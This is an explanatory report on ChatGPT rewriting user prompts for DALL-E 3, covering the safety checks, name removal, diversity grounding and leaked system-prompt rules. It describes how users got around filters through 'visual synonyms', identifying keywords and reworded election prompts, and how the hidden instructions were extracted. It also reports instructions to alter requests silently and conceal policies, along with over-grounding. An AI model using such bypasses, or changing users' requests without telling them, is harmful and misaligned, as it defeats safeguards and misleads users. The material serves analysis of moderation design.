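# Chat assistants that rewrite prompts for image generators, and attempts to get around them

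## How a language model came to stand between the user and the image generator

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. OpenAI, the company behind the chat assistant ChatGPT, makes a series of these models called DALL-E. At first, users sent their prompts directly to the model. In October 2023, OpenAI put DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT. Users now told the assistant what they wanted, and GPT-4, the language model behind the assistant, wrote the prompt.

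In this report, the generator is the image model, the rewriter is the language model, and the revised prompt is the text the rewriter sends in place of the user's own. OpenAI rewrote prompts for a technical reason, the way it had trained DALL-E 3, and also used this step for safety, such as removing the names of public figures. The idea has remained in use since DALL-E 3. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a thinking mode that reasons about a basic prompt, and can search the web, before producing the finished image.

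### What the generator does with a prompt

DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to pictures and teach the model to remove it, using each picture's caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise alone and removes it step by step until an image remains. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026), a survey of the field, traces how these models moved from working on pixels to working on a compressed version of the picture, which takes less computation.

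The prompt enters through a text encoder, a network that turns words into lists of numbers. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, OpenAI's 2023 paper on how it trained DALL-E 3, describes the smaller test models that preceded that system. In those models, a denoising network used the encoded prompt as it removed noise from a grid of 32 by 32 points, and a decoder expanded the grid into a picture 256 pixels wide. The starting noise depends on a number called the seed, so the same prompt with a new seed gives a different picture.

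A generator of this kind turns text into a picture, using associations with words that it learned from captions. It cannot hold a conversation to clarify what the user meant.

### DALL-E 2 and direct prompting

OpenAI began previewing DALL-E 2 to a small group in April 2022 and opened it as a beta that July. The company trained the model on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, according to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. In *First impressions of DALL-E, generating images from text*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) described the product as a text box with no settings to adjust, where he typed a prompt and got six images.

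A label on the prompt box advised users to start with a detailed description, and Willison found this good advice. The single word "Pelican" produced something he could have found with an image search. Detail made the results more interesting, but getting the right detail took work. He asked for a heavy metal album cover with a band of pelicans made of lightning and got ordinary pelicans. He reworded the prompt, then cut it down to the bird and the lightning, then added "digital art", which he called a universal cheat code. For realistic photographs, he added the name and focal length of a camera lens. People were learning to write in a style that suited the model, and a year later GPT-4 took over that job.

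Direct prompting also left OpenAI few ways to handle requests it did not like. It had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, but beyond that it relied mainly on filters. According to its product page, *DALL·E 2*, the company would generate nothing if the filters found a possible violation in a prompt or an uploaded image. Some of the filters blocked single words. Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* gave "shooting" as an example. DALL-E 2 refused Willison's original request for a "death metal" album cover because of the word "death". It also refused his request for an Agatha Christie murder mystery with a cast of raccoons, presumably because of the word "murder". Users who kept trying to break the rules risked suspension, according to an NPR report that LAist, a Los Angeles news site, carried in 2022.

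These filters may have been crude, but OpenAI detected few violations. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that users had made over 3 million images by May 2022. Fewer than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared were flagged as possible violations, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. But these figures cover only a small group of trusted early users and leave out images that nobody downloaded or shared. They also don't count harmless requests that the filters blocked, like the one for death metal pelicans. A word filter can block a prompt or let it through, but it can't turn a bad prompt into an acceptable one.

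Users discovered one exception to direct prompting. In July 2022, OpenAI announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* a technique that acted on prompts about a person of unstated race or gender, such as "firefighter", but did not explain how it worked. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research then asked for a person holding a sign and left the words on the sign unfinished. The picture showed a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reported this and similar cases, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the magazine that the company modified "underspecified" prompts. OpenAI was therefore changing prompts without showing users the changes more than a year before DALL-E 3, though it seems to have added only a word or two and left the rest of the prompt as written.

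### Why DALL-E 3 called for longer prompts

DALL-E 2 often ignored parts of a prompt or mixed them up, as the lightning pelicans show. Betker and colleagues blamed the captions in the training data. People who caption pictures online tend to name the main subject and leave out the background, the colours, and the number and position of objects. Often the text does not describe the picture at all. In one example from the paper, the web text paired with a photograph of a white bathtub was an advertisement for a plumbing retailer.

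To write new captions, the team built a captioner, a language model that takes a compressed representation of an image and describes it in words. They trained it further on long descriptions that covered surroundings, style, colours and any visible text. For the bathtub image, it wrote a paragraph that mentioned a wooden accent wall, three pendant lights and a potted plant.

To test whether such captions helped, Betker and colleagues trained three otherwise identical image models. They trained one on the original captions, one on a mix with 95% short machine-written captions, and one on a mix with 95% long ones. They then measured how closely each model's pictures matched a given text. On human captions, both models trained with machine-written captions scored slightly higher than the first model, and on long descriptive captions they scored much higher. The team also varied the share of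 long captions between 65% and 95%, and models trained with higher shares always scored better. They trained DALL-E 3 on 95% machine-written captions and 5% human ones.

Image models do poorly on text unlike the text they trained on, and DALL-E 3 had trained almost entirely on paragraphs, so an eight-word prompt was unfamiliar to it. Betker and colleagues concluded that the model would work best if they gave it only highly descriptive captions. Few users could be expected to write those, so they had GPT-4 expand users' prompts, which they called "upsampling".

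The instructions told GPT-4 to turn short requests into descriptions of 15 to 80 words, and included some worked examples. In one, the user asks for a frog playing dominoes, and the sample answer describes a frog in a jacket and jeans playing against an elderly raccoon in a forest.

The team then measured the effect on DrawBench, a set of prompts that image models commonly get wrong. They ran each prompt as written and again after GPT-4 had expanded it. A version of GPT-4 that can read images judged whether each picture was correct.

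| Generator | Correct with the short prompt | Correct with GPT-4's longer prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% | 10.6 |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% | 3.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% | 4.2 |

DALL-E 3 gained about three times as much as DALL-E 2 from the longer prompts, as the training explanation predicts. This does not prove the explanation, because the models differ in many other ways. Even with the short prompts, DALL-E 3 did better than either rival did with the long ones.

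The judge compared each picture with the original short prompt and had instructions to ignore any objects the prompt did not mention. The 81% therefore measures whether the things people requested appeared in the picture, not whether they wanted the rest.

### One request in October 2023

DALL-E 3 became available to ChatGPT Plus and Enterprise subscribers on October 19, 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI integrates its latest image generator DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT app*, 2023). OpenAI's safety report on the model, *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), explains that the company had tuned the combination of GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 so that GPT-4 would turn a vague request into a more detailed prompt. A week after the launch, Willison's *Now add a walrus* (2023) published a record of one conversation that shows the two models working together.

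Before Willison typed anything, ChatGPT had received a system prompt, hidden text in which the developer tells a chat model how to behave and use its tools. This one set a default of four varied prompts per request. He then wrote, "A super posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco F1".

ChatGPT turned this sentence into four prompts, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image. The photo prompt was forty words long, compared with Willison's eleven. It specified that the monocle was gold, the bird was perched on a railing and the passing cars were blurred. Three of the prompts replaced "posh" with "refined", "sophisticated" or "elegant". All four included water, and three included yachts on it. ChatGPT returned four images, and Willison could click on each one to read its prompt.

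The rewriter sends its text to the generator in a tool call, a structured message that a chat model uses to request an action from another program. Willison captured one with his browser's developer tools, from a later point in the same conversation. The message is in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. It lists "assistant", meaning ChatGPT, as its author and "dalle.text2im" as its recipient. The request contains a list of prompts (only one in this case), an image size of 1024 by 1024 pixels, and a seed. It does not include Willison's own message, so the generator worked only from ChatGPT's text.

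That explains how the follow-up edits worked. After the first four images, Willison wrote "More like the first one please", which would mean nothing to a generator that receives one prompt at a time. ChatGPT could refer to the conversation, and it wrote four new prompts, all for photos. When he asked it to add a walrus, it put one in every prompt. One of the resulting pictures showed a single creature with tusks, feathers and a monocle, but this was the generator's error, because the prompt had clearly described two animals.

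Later Willison had ChatGPT turn the animals into Muppets and asked for the seed of the third image. He then asked for bow ties on both characters using that seed, and the captured message comes from this edit. ChatGPT repeated the earlier prompt almost word for word and added the two bow ties. The image generator made a new picture from this prompt rather than retouching the old one. The two pictures looked very similar, though the boats had shifted and a top hat had appeared. Willison was surprised, because he expected even a tiny change in wording to produce a very different image.

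### Where a request can be changed or stopped

The pelican met no resistance. A request that raised concerns could run into trouble at several points on the same path, which OpenAI set out in its safety report:

1. The user's message arrives. A prompt check, which may be a classifier, a blocklist or another model, can stop a request before any image exists. OpenAI ran classifiers over the messages between users and ChatGPT. It also kept blocklists of terms, without specifying whether it applied them to the user's words, to the revised prompt or to both.
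2. ChatGPT decides whether to help. In a chat-model refusal it declines to call the generator. Had it refused the pelican, there would have been no tool call and nothing for DALL-E 3 to draw.
3. ChatGPT writes the revised prompt. Here the request changes, sometimes only in style and sometimes in substance.
4. The generator makes the image. OpenAI had filtered the most explicit material out of the training data, which limits what the model can draw well but does not block any particular request.
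5. An output check inspects the finished picture before the user sees it and can withhold it. If the check found sexualised content, the system could also send the prompt through again with a setting that steered the generator away from such images.

The output check exists because a prompt doesn't reliably predict the image it will produce. Early versions of DALL-E 3 sometimes produced suggestive images from innocent prompts, including one about a picnic in a park. A check on the text alone would not have caught these. OpenAI's launch announcement, *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, accordingly described safety checks on both the prompts and the resulting images.

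Some users try to get past these controls with a jailbreak, a message worded to make a model do something its developer's rules forbid. The pelican conversation contained no jailbreaks, but requesting a banned image under a false pretext would be one. DALL-E 2 had a filter that Willison was confident anyone could easily avoid, though he did not try for fear of losing his account. A simple change of vocabulary is less likely to get past the rewriter, because it processes the whole request and can identify its purpose. But the rewriter also follows instructions written in ordinary language, and it receives the user's messages in the same form as OpenAI's rules.

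## The safety work given to the rewriter at the launch of DALL-E 3

OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 3 is dated October 3, 2023, about two weeks before ChatGPT subscribers got the model. A system card describes the risks a developer found in a model and what it did about them. OpenAI listed prompt rewriting as one of six protections. When ChatGPT turned a request into a prompt, OpenAI also had it remove the names of public figures, add specific attributes to people the user had described only vaguely, and describe branded objects in generic terms.

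This gave the company an alternative to refusing requests. *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*, an article in The Decoder from the time of the launch, called the design "a stealth moderation system" because ChatGPT could repair a request that seemed to break the rules by accident. "Stealth" is a little strong, since users could click on an image and read its prompt, as Willison did. But they had to think to look, and the leaked instructions told ChatGPT to make some of these changes silently.

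### What each protection could catch

The six protections work on different material, so they have different gaps.

| Protection | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filter | Pictures, before training begins | Harmful scenes that the model can assemble from harmless pictures |
| Chat-model refusal | The conversation | Anything that appears only in the finished picture |
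| Prompt check by classifier | Messages between the user and ChatGPT | Harmful requests in innocent wording |
| Prompt check by blocklist | Particular words and names | Descriptions that avoid those words |
| Prompt transformation | The request, as ChatGPT rewrites it | What the generator makes of the new wording |
| Output check | The finished picture | The user's purpose, and harm that depends on context |

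Filtering training data can remove harmless pictures and introduce bias. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI set its filters to remove too much rather than too little, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures broke no rule. They also cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, compared with 6% for "man". A test model that OpenAI trained on filtered pictures drew "a ceo" almost exclusively as a man. The company largely corrected the imbalance in word frequencies by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training.

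For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters on sexual and violent pictures in the training data and added narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This left more data for training and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. It presumably also left more borderline material in the data, which made the later protections more important. Filters for explicit material do little to remove public figures, because most photographs of politicians are neither sexual nor violent.

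Three of the other protections worked on text. ChatGPT already refused some sensitive requests, and OpenAI relied on those refusals for images too. The company also ran its existing text classifier, the Moderation API, on the conversation. Finally, it used blocklists based on its experience with DALL-E 2, its own search for risks, and results from early users.

### Removing the names of public figures

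Before the launch, OpenAI gave an early version of DALL-E 3 to a small number of ChatGPT users and some trusted users on Discord, a chat platform. It analysed more than 100,000 requests from this alpha trial and found about 3,500 images of public figures, which it put at less than 2.6%. Sometimes a request produced such an image without naming anyone, for example by asking for "a famous pop-star".

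The system card includes three examples of name removal. One request was for Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii, wearing a floral shirt and playing a ukulele. The modified prompt began with "A political leader" and kept the beach, the shirt and the ukulele. In a request for LeBron James riding in the Kentucky Derby, the rewriter replaced his name with "A professional basketball player". A request for Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit became one for "a well-respected elderly black politician" in the same suit.

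OpenAI presented these as failures. The early version sometimes drew the famous person even when the rewritten prompt no longer contained the name. The Mandela prompt suggests that this is hard to prevent because a rewriter that keeps enough detail to preserve the user's idea may also keep enough to identify the person.

The company responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist, and a check for public figures in finished images, and then ran two tests.

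For the first test, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts asking for public figures, and OpenAI ran them through DALL-E 3 with its protections in place. A classifier marked the images that contained faces, the image-reading version of GPT-4 identified the faces, and people reviewed the labels. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version and in none from the launch version.

The early result is surprisingly low for prompts that all asked for a famous person. The three examples suggest that ChatGPT was already removing names, so the new measures probably dealt with cases that name removal had missed. The launch result does not rule out some failures, because zero in 500 would not be very unusual even if the true rate were 0.6%.

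The second test used 500 prompts from the alpha trial that OpenAI had previously found likely to produce pictures of public figures. These were less explicit than GPT-4's prompts because they came from real use. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a picture of a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% produced pictures without one.

Rewriting could have worked as OpenAI intended only in this last group, by giving the user an acceptable picture instead of a refusal. But OpenAI did not report how many of these prompts ChatGPT had changed. Some may not have named anyone, and for others the generator may have failed to draw a likeness, so 36.5% is an upper limit on what rewriting achieved in this test. The figure also includes an unknown number of disappointed users. OpenAI's product page, *About DALL·E 3*, said the system had measures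 to decline requests for a public figure by name, so someone who asked for Kim Jong-un might have expected a refusal and instead received a picture of an anonymous politician with a ukulele.

The refusals are better evidence of how far OpenAI could rely on the rewriter. ChatGPT let 66.2% of the prompts through, and the image component then stopped 44% of those. If rewriting had reliably made the prompts safe, the image component should have stopped far fewer, unless it was blocking many harmless pictures by mistake. Of the requests that produced a picture, about one in fifty produced one of a public figure.

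A later outside test measured name removal directly. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned 200 news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts. They sent all 400 to DALL-E 3 each week for 18 weeks, from August to November 2024. They used OpenAI's API, which lets other programs call its models. OpenAI automatically rewrites prompts sent through the API too.

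Every original prompt named a politician, but only 1% of the rewritten prompts did. In most of those cases, the rewriter had treated "Vance" as a first name, as in "a man named Vance". It changed Tim Walz to "a Caucasian male politician" and Josh Shapiro to "a male public figure". The prompts otherwise kept most of their meaning. Greene and colleagues compared each original with its rewrite using a standard measure of similarity in meaning, with a maximum of 1, and the average never fell below 0.92.

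Blocking was much less consistent. The system blocked 17% of the 7,200 requests, but when it blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked a lightly reworded version only 25% of the time. Of the prompts it blocked at least once, about 82% got through in more than half of the weeks. Greene and colleagues thought rewriting probably caused the disagreement between versions, since it alters prompts before they reach the generator.

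The study is good evidence that the rewriter removed names, but weaker evidence about likenesses, because the researchers counted names in prompts and did not measure how often the resulting faces resembled the politicians. OpenAI also continued to rely on refusals in ChatGPT. OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for DALL-E images of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Walz in the month before the election. The company gave no figure for requests that succeeded.

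OpenAI gave no example of a rewritten brand name and no test results for brands. It warned that the generator may draw the branded version of some common objects in a realistic scene, because people strongly associate those objects with a brand. Removing a brand name from the prompt doesn't remove the design from the model. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3 can generate copyrighted motifs without explicit prompt* reported that someone had used ChatGPT to get a copy of Nintendo's mascot without naming it. OpenAI also added a refusal for requests to imitate a living artist's style and kept a blocklist of living artists' names.

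### Harmless words for disallowed content

The rewriter replaces the names it removes with descriptions, and users can make the same kind of substitution to get forbidden pictures. OpenAI's testers found that early versions of the system were vulnerable to "visual synonyms", harmless words that can produce disallowed content because they describe something that looks the same. OpenAI's example was a phrase that describes the appearance of blood without using the word. Such a prompt contains no words for a blocklist to match, and a text classifier may not flag it. Outside experts whom OpenAI had asked to look for failures also got images of recognisable public figures by replacing their names with keywords that suggested who they were.

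The rewriter is harder to get around this way than a word list, but it can also create the problem by accident. The early generator could produce an image of Kim Jong-un from the harmless text "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii". A check of the revised prompt alone would have found no name.

OpenAI concluded that checks on text were not enough, so it built a classifier to detect racy images (those with nudity or sexual content) in the generator's output. At first, it labelled the classifier's training images by whether their prompts looked safe, but prompts that looked unsafe could produce safe images. It therefore relabelled the images with a Microsoft tool that examines the picture itself, after people had checked 1,024 images to find a suitable threshold.

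Images with only a small offensive area were another difficulty. OpenAI made such training examples by pasting racy images over a fifth of the area of harmless ones. It also pasted harmless images into other harmless images, so that the classifier would not simply learn to detect pasting. When checking a finished picture, the classifier examined three overlapping sections rather than just the centre.

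These changes greatly improved recall, the share of violating images that the classifier catches. On 64 difficult images, many with small offensive areas, recall rose from 1.6% (one image) to 78.1% (50 images). On images from the alpha trial, it rose from 73.5% to 93.9%. The final classifier still wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless images in a general test set, down from 22.3%.

At launch, when the classifier also guided second attempts, 0.7% of a set of innocent but risky prompts still produced suggestive pictures. This figure is unrelated to the 0.7% in the public-figure test.

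An output check of this kind works when the problem is visible in the picture. Misleading pictures are harder to catch, because an image of a closed polling station may be harmless in a film but harmful on election day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tested 40 election prompts on ChatGPT Plus and three other image tools. Half the prompts described Trump or Biden in compromising situations, and half described voting scenes such as ballots in the rubbish. The researchers tried each prompt as written and then reworded it to get around the tool's rules.

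ChatGPT Plus blocked all the images of candidates but produced misleading voting scenes in 55% of the tests. None of the original prompts gave a realistic image, so all of these failures came from rewording. OpenAI's protections around names worked well for candidates, but they did not apply to prompts for scenes such as a box of ballots, which contain no name for the rewriter to remove.

Later researchers have tended to combine rewriting with a check of the picture. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) criticised methods that rewrite prompts without looking at the resulting images, because such methods can let unsafe images through and change safe prompts needlessly. Their method uses a model that reads both text and images to examine the prompt and picture together, then refine the prompt. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via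 Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) describes a simpler remedy. If a rewritten prompt still produces an unsafe picture, the system adds a phrase asking for a safer style and tries again. The method in *SPOT* (2026) leaves safe prompts alone, looks for the nearest safer wording for risky ones, and then checks the image.

### Grounding people

The images of people from the alpha trial showed mostly young, white women. DALL-E 3 fell back on defaults whenever a prompt didn't specify a person's appearance. OpenAI responded with grounding, which means adding specific attributes, such as a person's gender or descent, to prompts that lack them.

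In one example in the system card, ChatGPT expanded the request "A portrait of a veterinarian" into several fuller scenes, and OpenAI compared pictures from before and after it had tuned the instructions to address bias. OpenAI had tried something similar with DALL-E 2 in July 2022, and reported that users in its internal evaluations were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. With DALL-E 3, ChatGPT could use the whole request to determine whether a person's description needed more detail, and write that detail into the scene.

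Describing only one person in a group may not be enough to control how the others look. OpenAI tried a prompt in which a woman played the violin beside a guitarist. When the prompt described the guitarist as Asian, the violinist, whose race it did not mention, tended to look Asian too. When it described the guitarist as African, the violinist did not change in the same way. A rewriter meant to produce a particular mix of people therefore had to describe each of them.

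OpenAI compared several ways of grounding prompts correctly. It could tune ChatGPT's system prompt, and also have a second language model rewrite the prompt ChatGPT wrote before it reached the generator. The scores below combine accuracy on several tasks that represent the behaviour OpenAI wanted. They are only meaningful relative to each other, so a score of 64 does not mean 64% of users got a suitable picture.

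| Second rewriting model | Original instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5, with further training for the task | 71.1 | 77.1 |

Tuning the instructions alone raised the score by 3.2 points. Adding a second model to the tuned instructions raised it by another 11.3 or 13.1 points, depending on the model. The best result came from GPT-3.5, an older and less capable model than GPT-4, after OpenAI had trained it further for this job.

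OpenAI launched with tuned instructions alone, the version that scored 64.0, although it knew that a second rewrite would follow its guidelines more closely. It cited trade-offs between latency, performance and user experience, and wanted to limit complexity. This is understandable in a consumer product, where another model call makes users wait longer for every picture. But it meant that grounding depended on ChatGPT following its instructions correctly the first time. OpenAI did not run the same comparison for name removal, so it is unclear whether a second model would have helped there too.

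### When the rewriter added too much

ChatGPT can also apply the grounding instruction too readily, which OpenAI called over-grounding. The system card gives the example of a request about tiny potato kings. In one version of the prompt, the kings wore crowns and overlooked a kingdom of potato farms, and every character was a potato. In another, the rewriter applied a rule about people to a scene that had none, adding a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens.

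Adding even one word to a prompt can change more of the image than intended. OpenAI compared two prompts about an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one described him as Japanese. The word changed the blurred scenery behind the man as well as his appearance.

OpenAI acknowledged that automatic changes could alter a prompt's meaning, carry their own biases, and conflict with what a user wanted. It called over-grounding a difficulty "especially during early iterations", which suggests that it had reduced the problem without eliminating it. It gave no rate for over-grounding at launch, which is a significant gap because a system could score well on adding diversity while also adding people where they don't belong, such as in pictures of potatoes. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a paper on a more recent image model, proposes the useful minimum standard that a well-designed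 rewriter should never do worse than leaving the prompt unchanged. It also describes its rewriter as a "first line of content moderation", so its developers wanted the same step to provide both safety and fidelity.

In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini assistant's generation of pictures of people after a much more public failure of this general kind. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests that should clearly not show a range. Some of the results were historically inaccurate. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning involved rewriting prompts, so the episode is only a partial parallel to DALL-E 3.

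Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the same conflict in DALL-E 3. They collected 756 examples of groups who took part in historical events and used Wikipedia to establish the participants' race or gender. They then asked for pictures of each group, with and without an added phrase requesting diversity. For race, they counted how often the pictures correctly included or left out each of seven categories.

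Without an added diversity phrase, DALL-E 3 was right 64.9% of the time. Accuracy fell to 56.6% with one such phrase and 56.4% with another. The researchers took these phrases from earlier studies, adapting one of them, so the drop does not measure how OpenAI's own instructions affected accuracy. If OpenAI's automatic rewriting was active in the API at the time, the 64.9% may already reflect some grounding by the company.

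Wan and colleagues also tried a more careful rewrite. They retrieved historical information about the event from Wikipedia, had a language model consider who had taken part, and added its conclusions to the prompt. With the diversity phrases still in the prompt, accuracy rose to 68.6% and 69.5%, higher than with no diversity phrase.

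## The leaked instructions for the DALL-E tool

OpenAI's system card lists the safety tasks the company gave the rewriter, but not the instructions themselves. Several users got those from ChatGPT in October 2023. A chat model receives its system prompt as text, just as it receives the user's messages, so it can repeat the prompt if someone finds a request that works.

Willison (2023) quoted the artist rule from a leaked prompt on his blog on October 7, twelve days before the model reached all Plus and Enterprise subscribers. In his later post about the pelican, he credited Dustin Miller with sharing the extracted prompt and linked to a copy he had obtained himself. The Decoder reported that Miller, who had developed a set of ChatGPT prompts called AutoExpert, later extracted and documented the instructions for OpenAI's custom chatbots too. The full October text appears in The Decoder's *DALL-E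 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*.

Some instructions became visible without anyone asking ChatGPT for them. Willison found one in his browser's record of the pelican conversation. It told ChatGPT, partly in capital letters, not to list the prompts in its reply. A bug in the iPhone app exposed another. According to The Decoder, people who started a conversation in a browser and then switched to the app could see a message that probably told ChatGPT how to respond when DALL-E 3 lacked the capacity to make every image.

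### Whether the text was genuine

OpenAI had not confirmed the instructions, and language models can invent plausible rules. But The Decoder found that ChatGPT gave the same text every time, even on different accounts. That would be unlikely if ChatGPT were making it up, because the text runs to hundreds of words and the model chooses its words partly at random. Willison also thought the text was genuine, because language models are good at repeating text they have just received and he had yet to see a documented case of a leaked prompt that turned out to be wrong.

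The pelican conversation provides stronger evidence. The leaked text ends by defining a tool called "text2im", with fields for size, prompts and seeds. The tool call that Willison captured had the same name and fields, which ordinary users never see. The leaked rules also called for four prompts, each starting with the type of image, which matches ChatGPT's first response about the pelican.

OpenAI's system card partly corroborates the leaked rules, as it describes the same grounding and name removal. To illustrate the problem of artists' styles, the card shows a "Picasso-inspired" cat next to a cat with the same description but no artist's name. Picasso is also the first example in the leaked rule on artists.

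The text was therefore very probably real, though users may have had different versions and ChatGPT may not always have followed it. One line required each prompt to be more than three sentences long, but the first four pelican prompts had two sentences each. Either OpenAI had changed that line by late October or ChatGPT didn't follow it.

### The rules in October 2023

Many of the rules were routine. ChatGPT had to translate requests into English, make no more than four images, and start without asking permission. The Decoder noted that translation can introduce errors, so users unhappy with their pictures might do better to write in English.

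The artist rule covered anyone whose last work was less than 100 years old, with Picasso and Kahlo as examples. Van Gogh and Klimt were old enough to name. For a more recent artist, ChatGPT had to follow three steps:

1. Replace the name with three adjectives that capture key aspects of the style.
2. Add an artistic movement or era associated with the artist.
3. Mention the artist's main medium, such as oil paint.

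If the user asked, ChatGPT could say that it couldn't reference the artist, but it was not to mention the policy. The system card described refusing requests for the style of a living artist. The rule in the leaked instructions was broader, since it also covered Kahlo, who died in 1954. It was also more permissive, because ChatGPT would still make a picture, and the three steps kept as much of the style as a short description could.

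Two rules about famous people conflicted. One barred images of politicians and other public figures and required ChatGPT to suggest other ideas. The other required it to "silently modify" any description that named or hinted at a specific person, keeping only the person's gender and physique. A request for a picture of a president fell under both, so ChatGPT could either decline or send the generator a prompt about an unnamed politician. The text gave neither rule priority, which may be one reason ChatGPT refused only about a third of the public-figure prompts in OpenAI's second test.

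The rule on silent changes applied even if ChatGPT didn't recognise the person, if the user had misspelled the name (the example was "Barake Obema"), or if the user had asked for no changes. A blocklist that looks for exact spellings would miss the misspelled name, but a language model can usually tell who is meant. The replacement had to avoid revealing titles, so a president became a "politician", a king a "public figure" and the Pope a "religious figure". A name could stay if it would appear only as text in the picture.

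The diversity rule required ChatGPT to state each person's descent and gender directly in any image with people. ChatGPT was to adjust only human descriptions, keep the number of people the same, and leave fictional characters' origins unchanged. Its choices had to be "grounded in reality". OpenAI's example was that people in the same occupation should not all share a gender or race. The rule made no explicit exception for historical scenes, so if a user asked for a medieval court, ChatGPT had to infer one from general phrases about reality and the intent of the original prompt.

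### Rules that depended on text alone

OpenAI wrote the tool definition in TypeScript, a programming language that lets developers declare what kind of data each field can hold. The size field allowed three values, for square, wide and tall images. The seeds field took a list of numbers. In a comment, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to fill this field with the earlier picture's seed when a user asked for a modification. ChatGPT added bow ties to Willison's Muppets this way.

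The prompts field took a list of strings, which could contain any text. A comment described the contents as the user's original description, "potentially modified to abide by the dalle policies". A program could check that a size was one of the three permitted values, but it couldn't determine from this format whether ChatGPT had removed a name, added a person's descent or changed nothing.

Many of the rules therefore depended on ChatGPT following written instructions, unless another protection also applied. OpenAI had other protections for public figures and living artists, but the system card mentions none for dead artists like Picasso. Grounding depended entirely on the instructions, because OpenAI had decided against a second rewriting model.

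### What had changed by February 2024

OpenAI revised the text within weeks. Kotrotsos (2023) posted a new version, *Dalle System prompt 27-11*, on November 27 on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Another user, sinsunsan (2023), posted the same rules on December 6 in *You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI*. Both lists skip from rule 1 to rule 3. The December copy includes instructions for another tool that the November one lacks, so it isn't simply a repost.

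The text had changed again by February 7, 2024, the date on the copy in *ChatGPT base prompt* (webchick, 2024). Conitzer and Leben, writing for the University of Oxford's AI ethics institute, quoted matching rules from February 15.

| Subject | October 2023 | November and December 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images per request | Four by default, and no more | One | One |
| Artists' styles | None from the last 100 years | None from artists or studios active after 1912 | Same as December |
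| Public figures | Suggest other ideas, or silently replace the name | Suggest other ideas, or replace the name | Draw someone of similar gender and physique who doesn't look like them |
| Named private individuals | Replace the name | Replace the name | Ask the user to describe them |
| Descent and gender | State for each person | State for each person, with all descents equally likely | No rule |
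| Copyrighted characters | No separate rule | Describe a different character | Same as December |
| Length of revised prompt | More than three sentences | About 100 words | About 100 words |
| Reusing an earlier picture | By seed | By image ID | By image ID |

In the February text, the biggest change to the rules on public figures was that ChatGPT had to make a picture of somebody else instead of declining the request. Yet ChatGPT was still rejecting many requests for images of American candidates before the November 2024 election. Either OpenAI had changed the instructions again by then, or the rejections came from ChatGPT's training or from other protections.

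Conitzer and Leben thought the new instructions were more focused on keeping OpenAI out of legal trouble. They cited the copyright lawyer Rebecca Tushnet, who has argued that American law probably lets companies train on copyrighted material as long as their models do not reproduce it. A rule that replaces a copyrighted character with a different one fits that argument, although the generator may still draw the original.

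By late November, the instructions no longer included the word "silently" or required ChatGPT to hide the artist policy, but a new instruction barred it from discussing copyright policies.

### The missing diversity rule

The November version made the diversity rule much stricter. It told ChatGPT to use all possible descents with "EQUAL probability" and gave six examples: Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. The rule was badly drafted. "Caucasian" and "White" usually mean the same thing, so a model that chose evenly from the examples would have made a third of the people white. The examples omitted East Asians. The rule also still required choices grounded in reality, where descents are not equally common.

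Conitzer and Leben used American doctors as an example. Black Americans are about 14% of the population but 6% of doctors. The US Census has five official racial groups, so giving each an equal chance would make 20% of the pictured doctors Black. A developer could also aim for 14%, to match the population, or 6%, to match the profession. Without any adjustment, the share might fall below 6%, because training pictures can underrepresent Black doctors even more than the profession does. Conitzer and Leben considered 14% and 6% the best candidates, though they acknowledged an argument for going higher to make up for past unfairness. They described equal probability as OpenAI's original approach, but the October text does not require it.

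The instructions Leben extracted on December 16, 2023 included the rule. A month later, Conitzer found that OpenAI had removed it. They reported "obvious effects" on the images and published two from January 2024, one of basketball players hanging out and one of scientists hanging out. This is thin evidence of an effect on the images, since there is one image for each prompt and no matching image from December. The rule's removal is much better established, because webchick's copy also lacks it.

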